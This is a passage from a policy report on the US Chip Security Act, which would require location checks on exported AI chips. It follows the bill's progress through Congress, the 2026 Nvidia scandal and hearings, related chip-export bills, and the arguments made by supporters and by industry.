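By contrast, the August 2025 amendment required the stronger mechanisms, and the June 2026 text made them optional. Overall, the later version gave Commerce more powers but fewer duties to use them.

The June text also added the seven-month study that precedes the rule and an annual Pentagon report on the use of AI by China's Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based missiles. The main changes between versions were as follows.

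| Version | Deadline for the mandate | What the checks must establish | Reporting to BIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced bill, May 2025 | 180 days | Where the chip is | Required if a company has credible information of a problem |
| Draft substitute text, 15 July 2025 | One year | Where the chip is, with audits and company certifications accepted | Same |
| Amendment to the fiscal 2026 NDAA, 29 August 2025 | One year | Same | Same |
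| Committee text, 26 March 2026 | One year | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, "to the maximum extent practicable" | Required |
| Amendment to the fiscal 2027 NDAA, 28 June 2026 | One year | Same question, to the extent consistent with Commerce's recommendations | Optional for Commerce |

### The House and Senate defence bills

The House passed its defence bill, H.R. 8800, on 22 July 2026. It is unclear whether the House adopted either of Huizenga's amendments. Even if it did not, the leaders who negotiate the final NDAA can still include the act.

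*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, a news report of 15 July that Senator Jim Banks's office republished, said that the Senate manager's amendment would include the act. A manager's amendment is a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill put together, usually after clearing them with colleagues. This one also contained the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren had led the push for all three bills.

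According to the report, the bills' inclusion was a sign of broad support among senior senators, and the administration had not publicly stated a view on them. Beijing denounced the measures within days. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described the move to add them to the defence bill as a new escalation in the technology rivalry.

But the Senate could not debate them. On 14 July, Democrats voted against opening debate on the defence bill because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost. The House then complicated matters by including the SAVE America Act, a disputed measure on voter eligibility, in a bill that authorised roughly $1.15 trillion of defence spending, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

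The full Senate had apparently not passed a version of the NDAA by mid-October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill the House had passed with the one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. By then the Chip Security Act's prospects depended partly on disputes unrelated to chips. They also depended on Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, which is responsible for export controls. Leaders usually ask the chair of the responsible committee to agree before they add a provision to the NDAA, and Scott had not publicly supported the chip bills.

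### The Nvidia scandal, November 2026

The Washington Examiner's *Sen. Tim Scott calls on Lutnick and Huang to testify* said that US intelligence officials appeared to suspect Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company in one of the largest suspected diversion cases, of links to the Chinese government.

The scandal also involved allegations against Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The Washington Examiner summarised two reports by the news site Axios. One alleged that Lutnick knew of the relationship and still approved sales of Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The other said he was the only cabinet member to resist President Trump's attempts to crack down on the movement of more advanced chips to Chinese AI companies through other countries. These allegations are relevant to the act because the June text leaves so many decisions to the commerce secretary.

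On the day Huang resigned, Scott wrote to both men asking them to testify on 3 December and threatened to subpoena them if they refused. Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned. Huang later told senators that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have administration officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return.

Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) reported that the affair was "breathing new life" into the chip bills. The timing supports this, since Scott endorsed them three weeks after the resignation. But the Chip Security Act was already advancing before the scandal. The Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it in March, and the Senate's managers had put it in their package in July. The Megaspeed reports concerned a large Nvidia customer whose chips were apparently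 not where they should have been, which is the kind of discrepancy the act's audits and pings are supposed to find. That probably made it harder for a senior Republican to hold the bills back.

### The December hearings and Scott's endorsement

Members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the select committee on China questioned Huang in private on 1 December. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the session lasted more than 11 hours. Two days later he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee.

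Scott opened that hearing by saying that national security "was jeopardized" and remained so. He listed smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access to chips as ways around the controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Chip Security Act addresses the first two. Scott also asked whether companies could hold such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", and said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter. Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also criticized the administration, asking why the government had let Huang put security at risk.

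Huang conceded the premise of the case for the act, telling Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. Several Republicans were unconvinced. Katie Britt of Alabama suggested that Huang's mistakes came from arrogance, and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska called on the committee to subpoena members of Nvidia's board.

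Lutnick did not testify that day. Carter (2026) reports in *Senate banking committee subpoenas Howard Lutnick* that he agreed to appear at a public hearing on 17 December after some back-and-forth over the arrangements. Mollman and Feldman explain that the committee authorised the subpoena in that headline only for use if he failed to come voluntarily.

Scott had endorsed the three chip bills shortly before the hearing began, but accounts differ on how much had been settled. Faisal, relaying Bloomberg, reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills in the NDAA and that Scott's was the last approval they needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a more cautious Politico report that Scott had "for the first time signaled his support" for measures that lawmakers on the committee wanted in the package. The Bloomberg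 account is more specific, but only a published text would confirm that the bills were included.

### Where the bill stood on 4 December 2026

The final defence bill had not been released by 4 December, and neither chamber had voted on it. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page listed the House's versions of the bill but no compromise with the Senate.

The wording of the Chip Security Act was therefore still uncertain. Negotiators could use the June text, return to the March text or write something new. According to Faisal's summary, the act would have Commerce require "location tracking or inventory monitoring". That phrase is closer to the choice of methods that Huizenga introduced in 2025 than to a universal tracking requirement. The summary is too short to show whether the final version requires companies to report failed checks or ties the mandate to Commerce's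 recommendations.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was as much as a 65 per cent chance that "at least a couple" of the three chip bills would pass, and he expected some policy concessions along the way. He gave no separate odds for the Chip Security Act. Marketplace published his estimate on the morning of 3 December, before the hearing, so it may not take account of Scott's endorsement.

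Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued in the same report that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted its military spending and money for the Iran war. Trump did veto the defence bill for fiscal 2021, but Congress overrode him. Another veto would be possible but might not succeed, and the removal of the GAIN AI Act in 2025 suggests that the chip provisions were more at risk before the final text appeared than afterwards.

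S. 1705 and H.R. 3447 will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Unless Congress passes the act by then, either in the defence bill or some other way, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

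## Other bills on AI chip exports before the same Congress

The Chip Security Act would help the government notice when a chip has gone to China illegally. Five other bills in the same Congress deal with matters it would not address: which chips companies may sell to China, China's access to the machines for making its own, payments to people who report smugglers, and Chinese companies' ability to rent chips in third countries. In early December 2026, two of the five, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, were part of the same defence bill negotiations as the Chip Security Act.

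| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act (H.R. 6875) | Brian Mast in the House; Jim Banks its main Senate backer | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for a period and let Congress review other sales | House committee approved it in January 2026; in the NDAA talks in December |
| GAIN AI Act | Jim Banks | Put American buyers ahead of buyers in China and other embargoed countries | Negotiators left it out of the fiscal 2026 NDAA in December 2025 |
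| MATCH Act (H.R. 8170, S. 4281) | Michael Baumgartner; Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim | Restrict chipmaking equipment and press allies to do the same | House committee approved it in April 2026; in the NDAA talks, but may slip to 2027 |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act (S. 1473) | Mike Rounds and Mark Warner | Pay whistleblowers who report illegal exports | Senate passed it on 20 May 2026; awaiting House action in late May |
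| Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) | Michael Lawler; Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden | Let BIS control the use of chips over the internet | House passed it on 12 January 2026; sent to the Senate Banking Committee |

### Which chips China may buy

Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act on 18 December 2025, after President Trump approved shipments of Nvidia's H200 to China. The committee advanced it on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one voting present, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). That version banned sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for two years. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* reported that the Senate's July draft cut the ban to 18 months. Faisal gives "at least 18 months" for the version under negotiation in December.

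Blackwell chips already face a presumption of denial under BIS's January 2026 policy, so the ban would change little while that policy lasts. The ban would mainly stop Commerce from relaxing the policy, as it did for the H200.

For other advanced chips, Mast's committee and the Senate Banking Committee would have 30 days to review licences and possibly block them, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). Mast compares this with the way Congress has reviewed foreign arms sales since 1976. To block an arms sale, both chambers must pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If the final bill follows that model, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto and stop a chip sale. Congress would still learn about large approvals before the chips shipped. The review would probably have covered the licences for more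 than 879,000 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026.

The bill also writes security requirements from the January H200 rule into law, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). Commerce would no longer be able to drop them by changing its own rule.

The dispute over the bill is about whether legal sales to China are a good idea. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes the administration's view that America gains more by selling chips to China, and collecting a 25 per cent tariff on them, than by leaving the market to Chinese makers. Location checks have no bearing on that question, because a working check would not flag an H200 that reached Shanghai under a licence as diverted.

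### The GAIN AI Act and its removal from the 2025 defence bill

Banks's GAIN AI Act (the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act) would have required companies such as Nvidia and AMD to offer their most powerful chips to American customers before selling them to China or any other country under a US arms embargo. It would have regulated the order of sales when chips were scarce, but it provided no way to find a chip that a buyer later passed on to someone else.

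Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, put the act in his manager's amendment to the fiscal 2026 defence bill, and the Senate passed the bill with the act included in October 2025. The House had passed its own version without the act on 10 September, so negotiators had to decide whether to keep it. Akin Gump's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025) notes that the House version also lacked the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act.

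By then the White House opposed the bill. In September David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, urged Senate Republicans to drop it. The administration was concerned that it would undercut the strategy of selling American technology worldwide and conflict with recent deals to sell chips to China, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Nvidia also lobbied against it. At the December 2026 hearing, Banks told Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill.

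On 3 December 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had left the act out. Nvidia's lobbying and the White House's opposition both pushed for this result, so their effects are hard to separate. Negotiators evidently objected to this particular bill rather than to every measure aimed at China, since they kept limits on American investment in Chinese technology. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) had predicted that those limits would stay, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, later confirmed that they had.

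The Chip Security Act entered the 2026 talks in a better position than the GAIN AI Act had been in. A House committee had approved it, and as of July the administration had not publicly opposed it. It also requires less of chipmakers, who could keep selling to the same customers if the chips had an accepted location check. But the GAIN AI Act had passed the Senate before negotiators removed it, so passage by one chamber does not guarantee that a provision will survive negotiations. The GAIN AI Act is not among the three bills in the 2026 talks.

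### The machines that make chips

China would have less need to smuggle American chips if it could make enough good ones itself. For that it needs equipment from a few foreign companies, such as ASML of the Netherlands, whose lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) would restrict China's access to that equipment. Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April. Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, lead the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill.

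The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which Baumgartner offered for that committee meeting, would have US agencies review which machines are "chokepoints" within 90 days of enactment. A machine is a chokepoint, roughly, if China and other countries of concern cannot make comparable ones in large numbers. The agencies would also identify the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Meanwhile, American diplomats would ask allied governments to ban sales of the machines to China and to restrict supplies and servicing for those factories.

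Allies would have 240 days to comply, with one possible extension of up to 60 days. If an ally had not adopted matching controls by then, Commerce would have to impose American controls on the equipment that the ally's companies export. Commerce could do this by claiming jurisdiction over machines that contain American parts. For sales to the listed factories, any controlled American content would be enough to give it jurisdiction. Commerce could lift its controls once the ally adopted its own.

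The original bill named two kinds of tool and five Chinese companies, and gave allies 150 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. An amendment then removed a blanket ban on one kind, which etches silicon at very low temperatures. Faisal reports that the December version again sets 150 days and that negotiators softened the rules on servicing. Companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned outright.

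ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* argues that the act would make controls on chipmaking equipment almost impossible to change, whereas an administration can now change them at will. Baumgartner's April text is less permanent than that, because it would expire after five years. Until then, though, Commerce would have much less freedom than it has today or would have under the Chip Security Act.

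The MATCH Act's place in the defence bill looked less secure by 8 December. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, said it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington that week to argue against it. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, so the Netherlands has a direct interest in the MATCH Act that it does not have in location checks on Nvidia's chips. Either measure could therefore become law without the other, even though House and Senate leaders had reportedly agreed to include both in the defence bill.

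### Paying people who report smuggling

Large-scale smuggling takes many people to write false orders, repack servers and drive them to the airport. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would offer these people a share of the resulting fine if they reported the smuggling to BIS. Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the bill in April 2025 with Warner, a Virginia Democrat, as a cosponsor. *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, published by Rounds's office, says the senators modelled it on the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets.

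Under the text the Senate passed, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), a whistleblower would have to volunteer "original information" that Commerce did not already have from another source. People who are not US citizens, such as a warehouse worker in Malaysia, could qualify for an award. Federal employees doing their jobs could not, nor could anyone on the main US sanctions and export blacklists. The programme would cover every kind of export control violation, despite the bill's name.

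Commerce would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, to open a formal investigation. It would update the whistleblower at least every 90 days. Rounds's office gives the interval as 30 days, but the passed text sets it at 90. Reports could be anonymous, although Commerce could require a name before paying.

If the information led to a fine, Commerce could, but would not have to, pay the whistleblower between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collected, depending on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. If BIS imposed and collected the maximum civil penalty of $80 million on a $40 million sale of servers, an award would be between $8 million and $24 million.

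Fines collected in cases that began with or depended on a whistleblower's information would go into a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund. The fund would pay for awards first, then for running the programme. Once Commerce had paid all outstanding awards, the fund would also pay for other enforcement of export controls. Anything left at the end of the year, apart from money set aside for expected awards, would go to the Treasury. BIS would have to cover the costs from its existing budget until the first fines arrived.

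This arrangement is weak in the most important cases, such as when a shell company ships its servers to China and then closes. The company is unlikely to pay a fine, and if it pays nothing, a 30 per cent share of the fine is worth nothing. Commerce might seize the servers or other property instead. One clause of the bill lists forfeiture among the results that the programme should reward, but the clauses on awards mention only fines. The House could fix this by also basing awards on the value of forfeited property, but it would then have to send the bill back to the Senate.

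The bill also limits awards for people who learn of a violation through compliance or audit work, such as the Super Micro compliance staff who found the dummy servers in 2025. Such people could generally claim an award only if they had reported the violation internally at least 120 days earlier, had good reason to think the company was obstructing an investigation, or were trying to prevent serious financial harm. The 120-day wait gives companies time to act on internal warnings, but it also gives smugglers about four more months to keep operating.

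Employers could not punish a whistleblower for a lawful report. A worker fired for reporting could sue in US federal court for reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs. This would be valuable to an employee in California, but an employee of a small reseller in Bangkok might find it hard to enforce a US judgment.

An insider can tell BIS what no location check would reveal, such as who forged the papers or that a company's attestation is false. But BIS would hear only about schemes that someone chose to report, while regular checks could cover every chip. Under the June text of the Chip Security Act, Commerce may decide not to make companies report failed checks. The bill could make up for this gap, because an employee who knew that servers had vanished would still have a reason to tell the government.

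The Senate passed S. 1473 on 20 May 2026 by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote. In late May, according to the wtfvote.us page *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, the bill was "held at the desk" in the House, which means the House had received it but had not sent it to a committee. The House would have to pass it before the Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Chips that stay in place but work for China

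BIS does not treat cloud computing as an export, because the customer receives computing power and the chips stay where they are. The Remote Access Security Act would amend ECRA so that BIS could require licences for remote access to controlled items and punish violations, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The power would apply where use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy, according to the bill text quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would allow, but not require, BIS to control remote access.

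The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Lawler, a New York Republican, had introduced a similar bill in 2024, which also passed the House but died in the Senate without a vote, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). Caixin Global adds that technology companies expect higher costs from stricter customer identity checks, and that the monitoring could raise privacy concerns. McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, sponsor the Senate version. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), dated 20 February, urged senators to prioritize the bill, but it still needed action from the Banking Committee.

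Some of what it aims to do may instead become law through the defence bill. Faisal reports that the version of the AI Overwatch Act in the talks on that bill also targets Chinese companies that use advanced chips in overseas data centres, and that McCormick backs this language. Faisal's summary does not give the wording, so it may differ from the bill that the House passed.

BIS has also acted without waiting for Congress. Its November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies controls the chips, whereas the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS license remote access to them. This power could matter most when no chip crosses a border, such as when a company in Beijing rents processors in Ohio. A later administration would also find a statute harder to undo than a rule, although BIS could still choose not to use the power.

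Suppose a data centre in Johor buys 1,000 Blackwell chips and rents all of them to a Chinese AI company. A ban on selling such chips to China would not by itself stop the purchase, because the buyer is Malaysian. Before November 2026, an employee who reported the arrangement might not have been reporting a violation. If remote access needed a licence, the employee could report a violation to BIS and perhaps earn an award under the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. BIS would need the data centre's customer records to prove the case, because pings and an audit would confirm that the chips were in Johor but not show who was renting them.

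## The case for a legal mandate

Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue for a law in roughly five steps:

1. Export controls matter only if the government finds out when someone breaks them.
2. BIS cannot find enough breaches through paperwork.
3. Sellers profit from a sale whether or not someone later diverts the chip, so they will not check enough unless the law requires it.
4. A cheap software check would do the job.
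5. The added assurance would let the United States export more chips to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia.

The fullest argument for a legal mandate is in *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, published by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Members of Congress usually make only part of this argument.

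### Why finding breaches matters

The export controls are meant to limit China's access to the best chips. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) cites Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on AI policy. He estimates that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap will reach 17 times by 2027. If so, Chinese companies have a strong reason to smuggle American chips. FDD Action also cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest AI model on smuggled Blackwell chips.

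Export controls have some effect even when BIS detects no violations. Nvidia complied by designing weaker chips for China, and smugglers have to pay for shell companies, false papers and repacking. Supporters of a mandate therefore need to show only that undetected smuggling removes much of the controls' benefit. Epoch AI's central estimate, that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, would support that claim.

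Detection must also lead to action. If a check finds a chip in Shenzhen, BIS can block the buyer's next order and help prosecutors build a case, even though the check does not bring the chip back. In the Super Micro case, Company-1 kept ordering servers for two years. If BIS had learned that servers from the first orders were missing, it might have stopped most of the later orders.

Some of the supporters' examples involve products the bill would not cover. The Action Fund mentions American chips found in Russian military equipment. In August 2026, Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. The Jetson is a small computer for robots and similar machines, and the bill would cover only products designed or marketed for data centres.

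### What BIS can find on its own

FDD Action says BIS "cannot keep up with diversion on this scale without technological solutions". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has partly agreed, saying that the agency catches significant smuggling but fears it is "just the tip of the iceberg".

Senator Tom Cotton and Huizenga quoted him in a March 2026 letter to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary (*Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick*, 2026). They also listed ways smugglers had hidden their trade. One ring bought Nvidia chips through straw purchasers and removed the manufacturer's labels. The leader of another was about to become chief technology officer of a cloud company when he was arrested. Export filings alone would probably not have exposed either ring.

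These cases show that paperwork misses a lot, but Congress could respond by paying for more inspectors instead of requiring new technology. BIS's November 2026 rule already gives the agency licence applications to examine for Malaysia and four other countries. The June text of the bill provides no money for BIS, whose staff would have to follow up on any missing chips.

The Action Fund argues that a mandate would make companies, not the government, responsible for proving that their chips are still in authorised places. BIS could then concentrate on the chips that nobody can account for, but only if it heard about them. FDD Action wants technology that would "require and enable companies to report potential diversion", but the June text lets Commerce leave out the duty to report.

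### What sellers gain by not looking

Nvidia is paid when it sells a chip and loses nothing directly if a reseller later sends that chip to China. Warren told the Senate Banking Committee that Jensen Huang had spent years "boosting the profits of his company" at the expense of national security, according to the transcript published by Hendrix. Lawmakers accused Huang of "willful blindness" after his closed-door session with House members, according to Scripps News' *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks* (2026).

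The law does little to offset this incentive. Suppose a server maker earns $10 million on a $40 million sale to a reseller it has doubts about. The maximum civil penalty is $80 million, but if the reseller diverts the servers, the seller is liable only if it had knowledge of the plan. The expected fine is smaller than the profit unless BIS has more than a one-in-eight chance of discovering the diversion and proving that knowledge. Investigating customers more closely also carries a risk, because a seller that finds evidence of diversion must stop selling to that customer or break the law.

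This calculation leaves out criminal charges, the loss of export privileges and reputational damage. It also assumes that turning the reseller away would cost the seller the whole $10 million. The Action Fund maintains that every chip sold to an adversary is one fewer for American firms, which is true only if chips are scarce. In that case, Nvidia could refuse a suspect buyer and sell the same chips to someone else for about the same profit. The incentive to ignore warning signs is stronger when supply is ample or a single customer is very large. Nvidia's contracts with Megaspeed were worth $13.3 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026).

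Nvidia's conduct fits the supporters' account fairly well. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Huang as saying there was "no evidence" of diversion, but in December 2026 he told senators that he believed smuggling was happening. Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their own chips. It did not say that it would require some foreign customers to use the software until 30 November 2026, after Huang's resignation and while the chip bills were before Congress.

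Nvidia's change of policy also shows that public pressure can work without a statute. But Nvidia could drop its requirement once the pressure eases, and a company that is alone in requiring checks may lose customers to a rival that does not. A legal mandate would also bind AMD and other competitors.

### Whether a cheap software check would do

The Action Fund argues that ping-based verification can use security features already in advanced chips, and that working prototypes on Nvidia chips confirm this. It adds that chips already transmit large amounts of data about their temperature and power use. This is weak evidence, because a chip that can report its temperature can't necessarily prove its location.

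Foster, who worked as a chip designer and physicist before entering Congress, has argued since May 2025 that "we have the technical tools". He later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

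Foster's account would be important if accurate, because Nvidia knows its chips better than anyone else. But he said the company never put the point in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. The two statements may also concern different things, since Nvidia's engineers could believe they can write the software while the industry association doubts it would work reliably in thousands of data centres.

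The software is also only part of the cost, because someone has to run the landmark servers and investigate chips that do not reply. Data centres cut off from the internet for security cannot answer a remote ping, and the Action Fund accepts on-site audits for them instead.

### More exports in return for checks

When Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate bill, he said that the new checks would let the United States keep widening access to its technology "without compromising our national security" (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries*, 2025). That week, the Trump administration had confirmed that it would repeal the Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule", which capped chip sales to all but 18 allies and partners (The Hill, *Cotton unveils legislation requiring location verification for advanced AI chip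 exports*). Checks on individual chips could replace some of the protection that the caps were meant to provide.

The Action Fund says that without location verification, BIS faces an "impossible choice". BIS can restrict exports broadly, which hinders smuggling but pushes foreign buyers towards Chinese chips, or it can approve more exports and accept more diversion. Location verification could make this trade-off less severe, though some smugglers would still succeed.

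Senator Tom Cotton applied the argument to Malaysia in a letter to Lutnick on 30 October 2025 (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2025). He wrote that less smuggling there would mean more American business in Southeast Asia. He suggested that Commerce test software and firmware checks with willing companies on chips sent to Malaysia, and that shipments with such checks might get priority at customs. The same reasoning would extend to Indonesia, where exporters have also needed licences for most buyers since 19 November 2026.

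A mandate would increase exports only if fear of diversion is limiting them and foreign buyers accept the location checks. BIS cited the risk of diversion as a reason for its November rule. But BIS also restricted chips that serve Chinese companies remotely, and a location check cannot show who is renting a chip.

BIS would then have to relax its controls, and no version of the bill requires it to. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced that May, raised the possibility of larger shipments to partner countries, but the June 2026 text omits that passage. Congress could make the reward more certain by directing BIS to presume approval for verified shipments to certain countries.

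### Who wants tighter controls and who wants more exports

Several of the bill's supporters mainly want to keep computing power from China. Banks and Warren have promoted it together with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Mast, who sponsors the AI Overwatch Act, said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement that giving China "any capability, inroad, or advantage" would be "nonsensical". Moolenaar also introduced the Cloud Security Act with Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat. The act would let cloud companies voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

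Cotton and Huizenga make the case for exports most directly. In their March letter they wrote that the world's computing infrastructure must run on American technology, which means selling chips "at scale", and that the checks would "open new markets". But neither simply advocates looser controls. Cotton has long warned the administration about smuggling and remote access, and he wants to sell chips to partner countries, not to China. The Action Fund makes both the export and the security arguments.

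One bill can appeal both to people who want fewer chips to reach China and to people who want larger sales to Malaysia, because it does not decide who may buy chips or how many. The first group expects the information the bill would produce to help catch smugglers, and the second expects it to show that chips sold to Malaysia stay there.

Their disagreement would probably surface once the results came in. If the first year of checks failed to account for 5 per cent of the chips sent to Malaysia, supporters of tighter controls could demand that BIS halt further sales there. Those who favour exports could reply that the other 95 per cent were where they should be, and that BIS should cut off only the buyers whose chips were missing.

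### Whether the bill asks for enough

Some supporters of location checks think the bill is too weak. Rehman objects that the deadline for the first mandate has doubled from 180 days to a year, as has the time allowed for setting up reports of diversion or tampering. At the average rate that Epoch AI estimates for 2024 and 2025, smugglers would move about 117,000 chips in the extra six months, although the mandate would stop only some of them.

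Rehman objects to merely "periodic" audits, drawing on the example of nuclear inspections, which combine scheduled and surprise visits. Rehman also criticises the optional record of chips' locations and users, but the record was already optional in the May 2025 text.

The choice of mechanism may matter more than the timetable. The bill Cotton and Huizenga sponsor would let Commerce accept an audit or an attestation for every buyer, in which case no chip would have to send a signal. In their own letter, they cited the dummy servers used "to fool auditors" in the Super Micro case as a reason for more modern methods, which suggests that audits might be inadequate.

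Commerce could issue its rule early, since the deadlines are upper limits, as Rehman acknowledges. It could also require surprise visits and insist on pings for risky buyers. But these options help only if Commerce wants to act. Cotton asked Lutnick in October 2025 to try technical checks in Malaysia, and in March 2026 Cotton and Huizenga asked him to start requiring them. The bill's supporters were still seeking a law to compel Commerce to act in December.

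Another reply is that the bill's flexibility won votes. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the revised bill 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from Representative Bill Huizenga's office. Before the vote, FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) urged members to vote yes and listed several of the bill's concessions, including consultation with industry and a clause meant to protect chip performance.

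The concessions probably made the vote easier, but it is hard to tell how many were necessary. The stricter introduced bill already had 30 cosponsors from both parties in November 2025, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2025). The committee's unanimous vote suggests that it might have passed something stronger. Even with the concessions, the Semiconductor Industry Association still opposed the bill in March 2026. However, the bill also had to get past the leaders of both chambers and the White House, who might have resisted a stricter version more.

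Foster told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he would introduce a bill stricter than the Chip Security Act, requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs and a check before a chip could connect. The Chip Security Act is meant to reveal that a chip has gone missing, whereas the new bill could make a smuggled chip harder to use.

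## What chipmakers and other companies argue and lobby for

Chipmakers have left most of the public opposition to the Chip Security Act to their trade associations. On 21 July 2025, seven technology associations wrote to the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to object to the bill, H.R. 3447. One was the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, AMD and Intel. The SIA repeated its opposition in *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) on 3 March 2026, about three weeks before the committee approved the bill.

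In the statement, the association's president, John Neuffer, said its members strongly oppose diversion but cannot support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He called the proposed features complex, costly and unproven, and warned that rushing to require them could undermine foreign trust in American chips. The 2025 letter makes the same case at greater length and asks for specific alternatives.

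The term "on-chip" accurately described H.R. 3447 as introduced, which was still the bill's formal text on 3 March. But the drafts had accepted audits and attestations since July 2025, neither of which puts anything on a chip. Once the committee approved a version with those options, the association's objection applied mainly to what Commerce might later require.

### Testing before a mandate

Above all, the associations wanted the government to find out whether the technology works before Congress requires it. They argued that a demonstration in a controlled setting reveals little about how a system would perform across tens of millions of chips and servers, some owned by people trying to defeat it. They wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards, to lead a review with companies and academics. In their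 view, Congress should consider a mandate only as a last resort, after NIST had tested the options for reliability and security.

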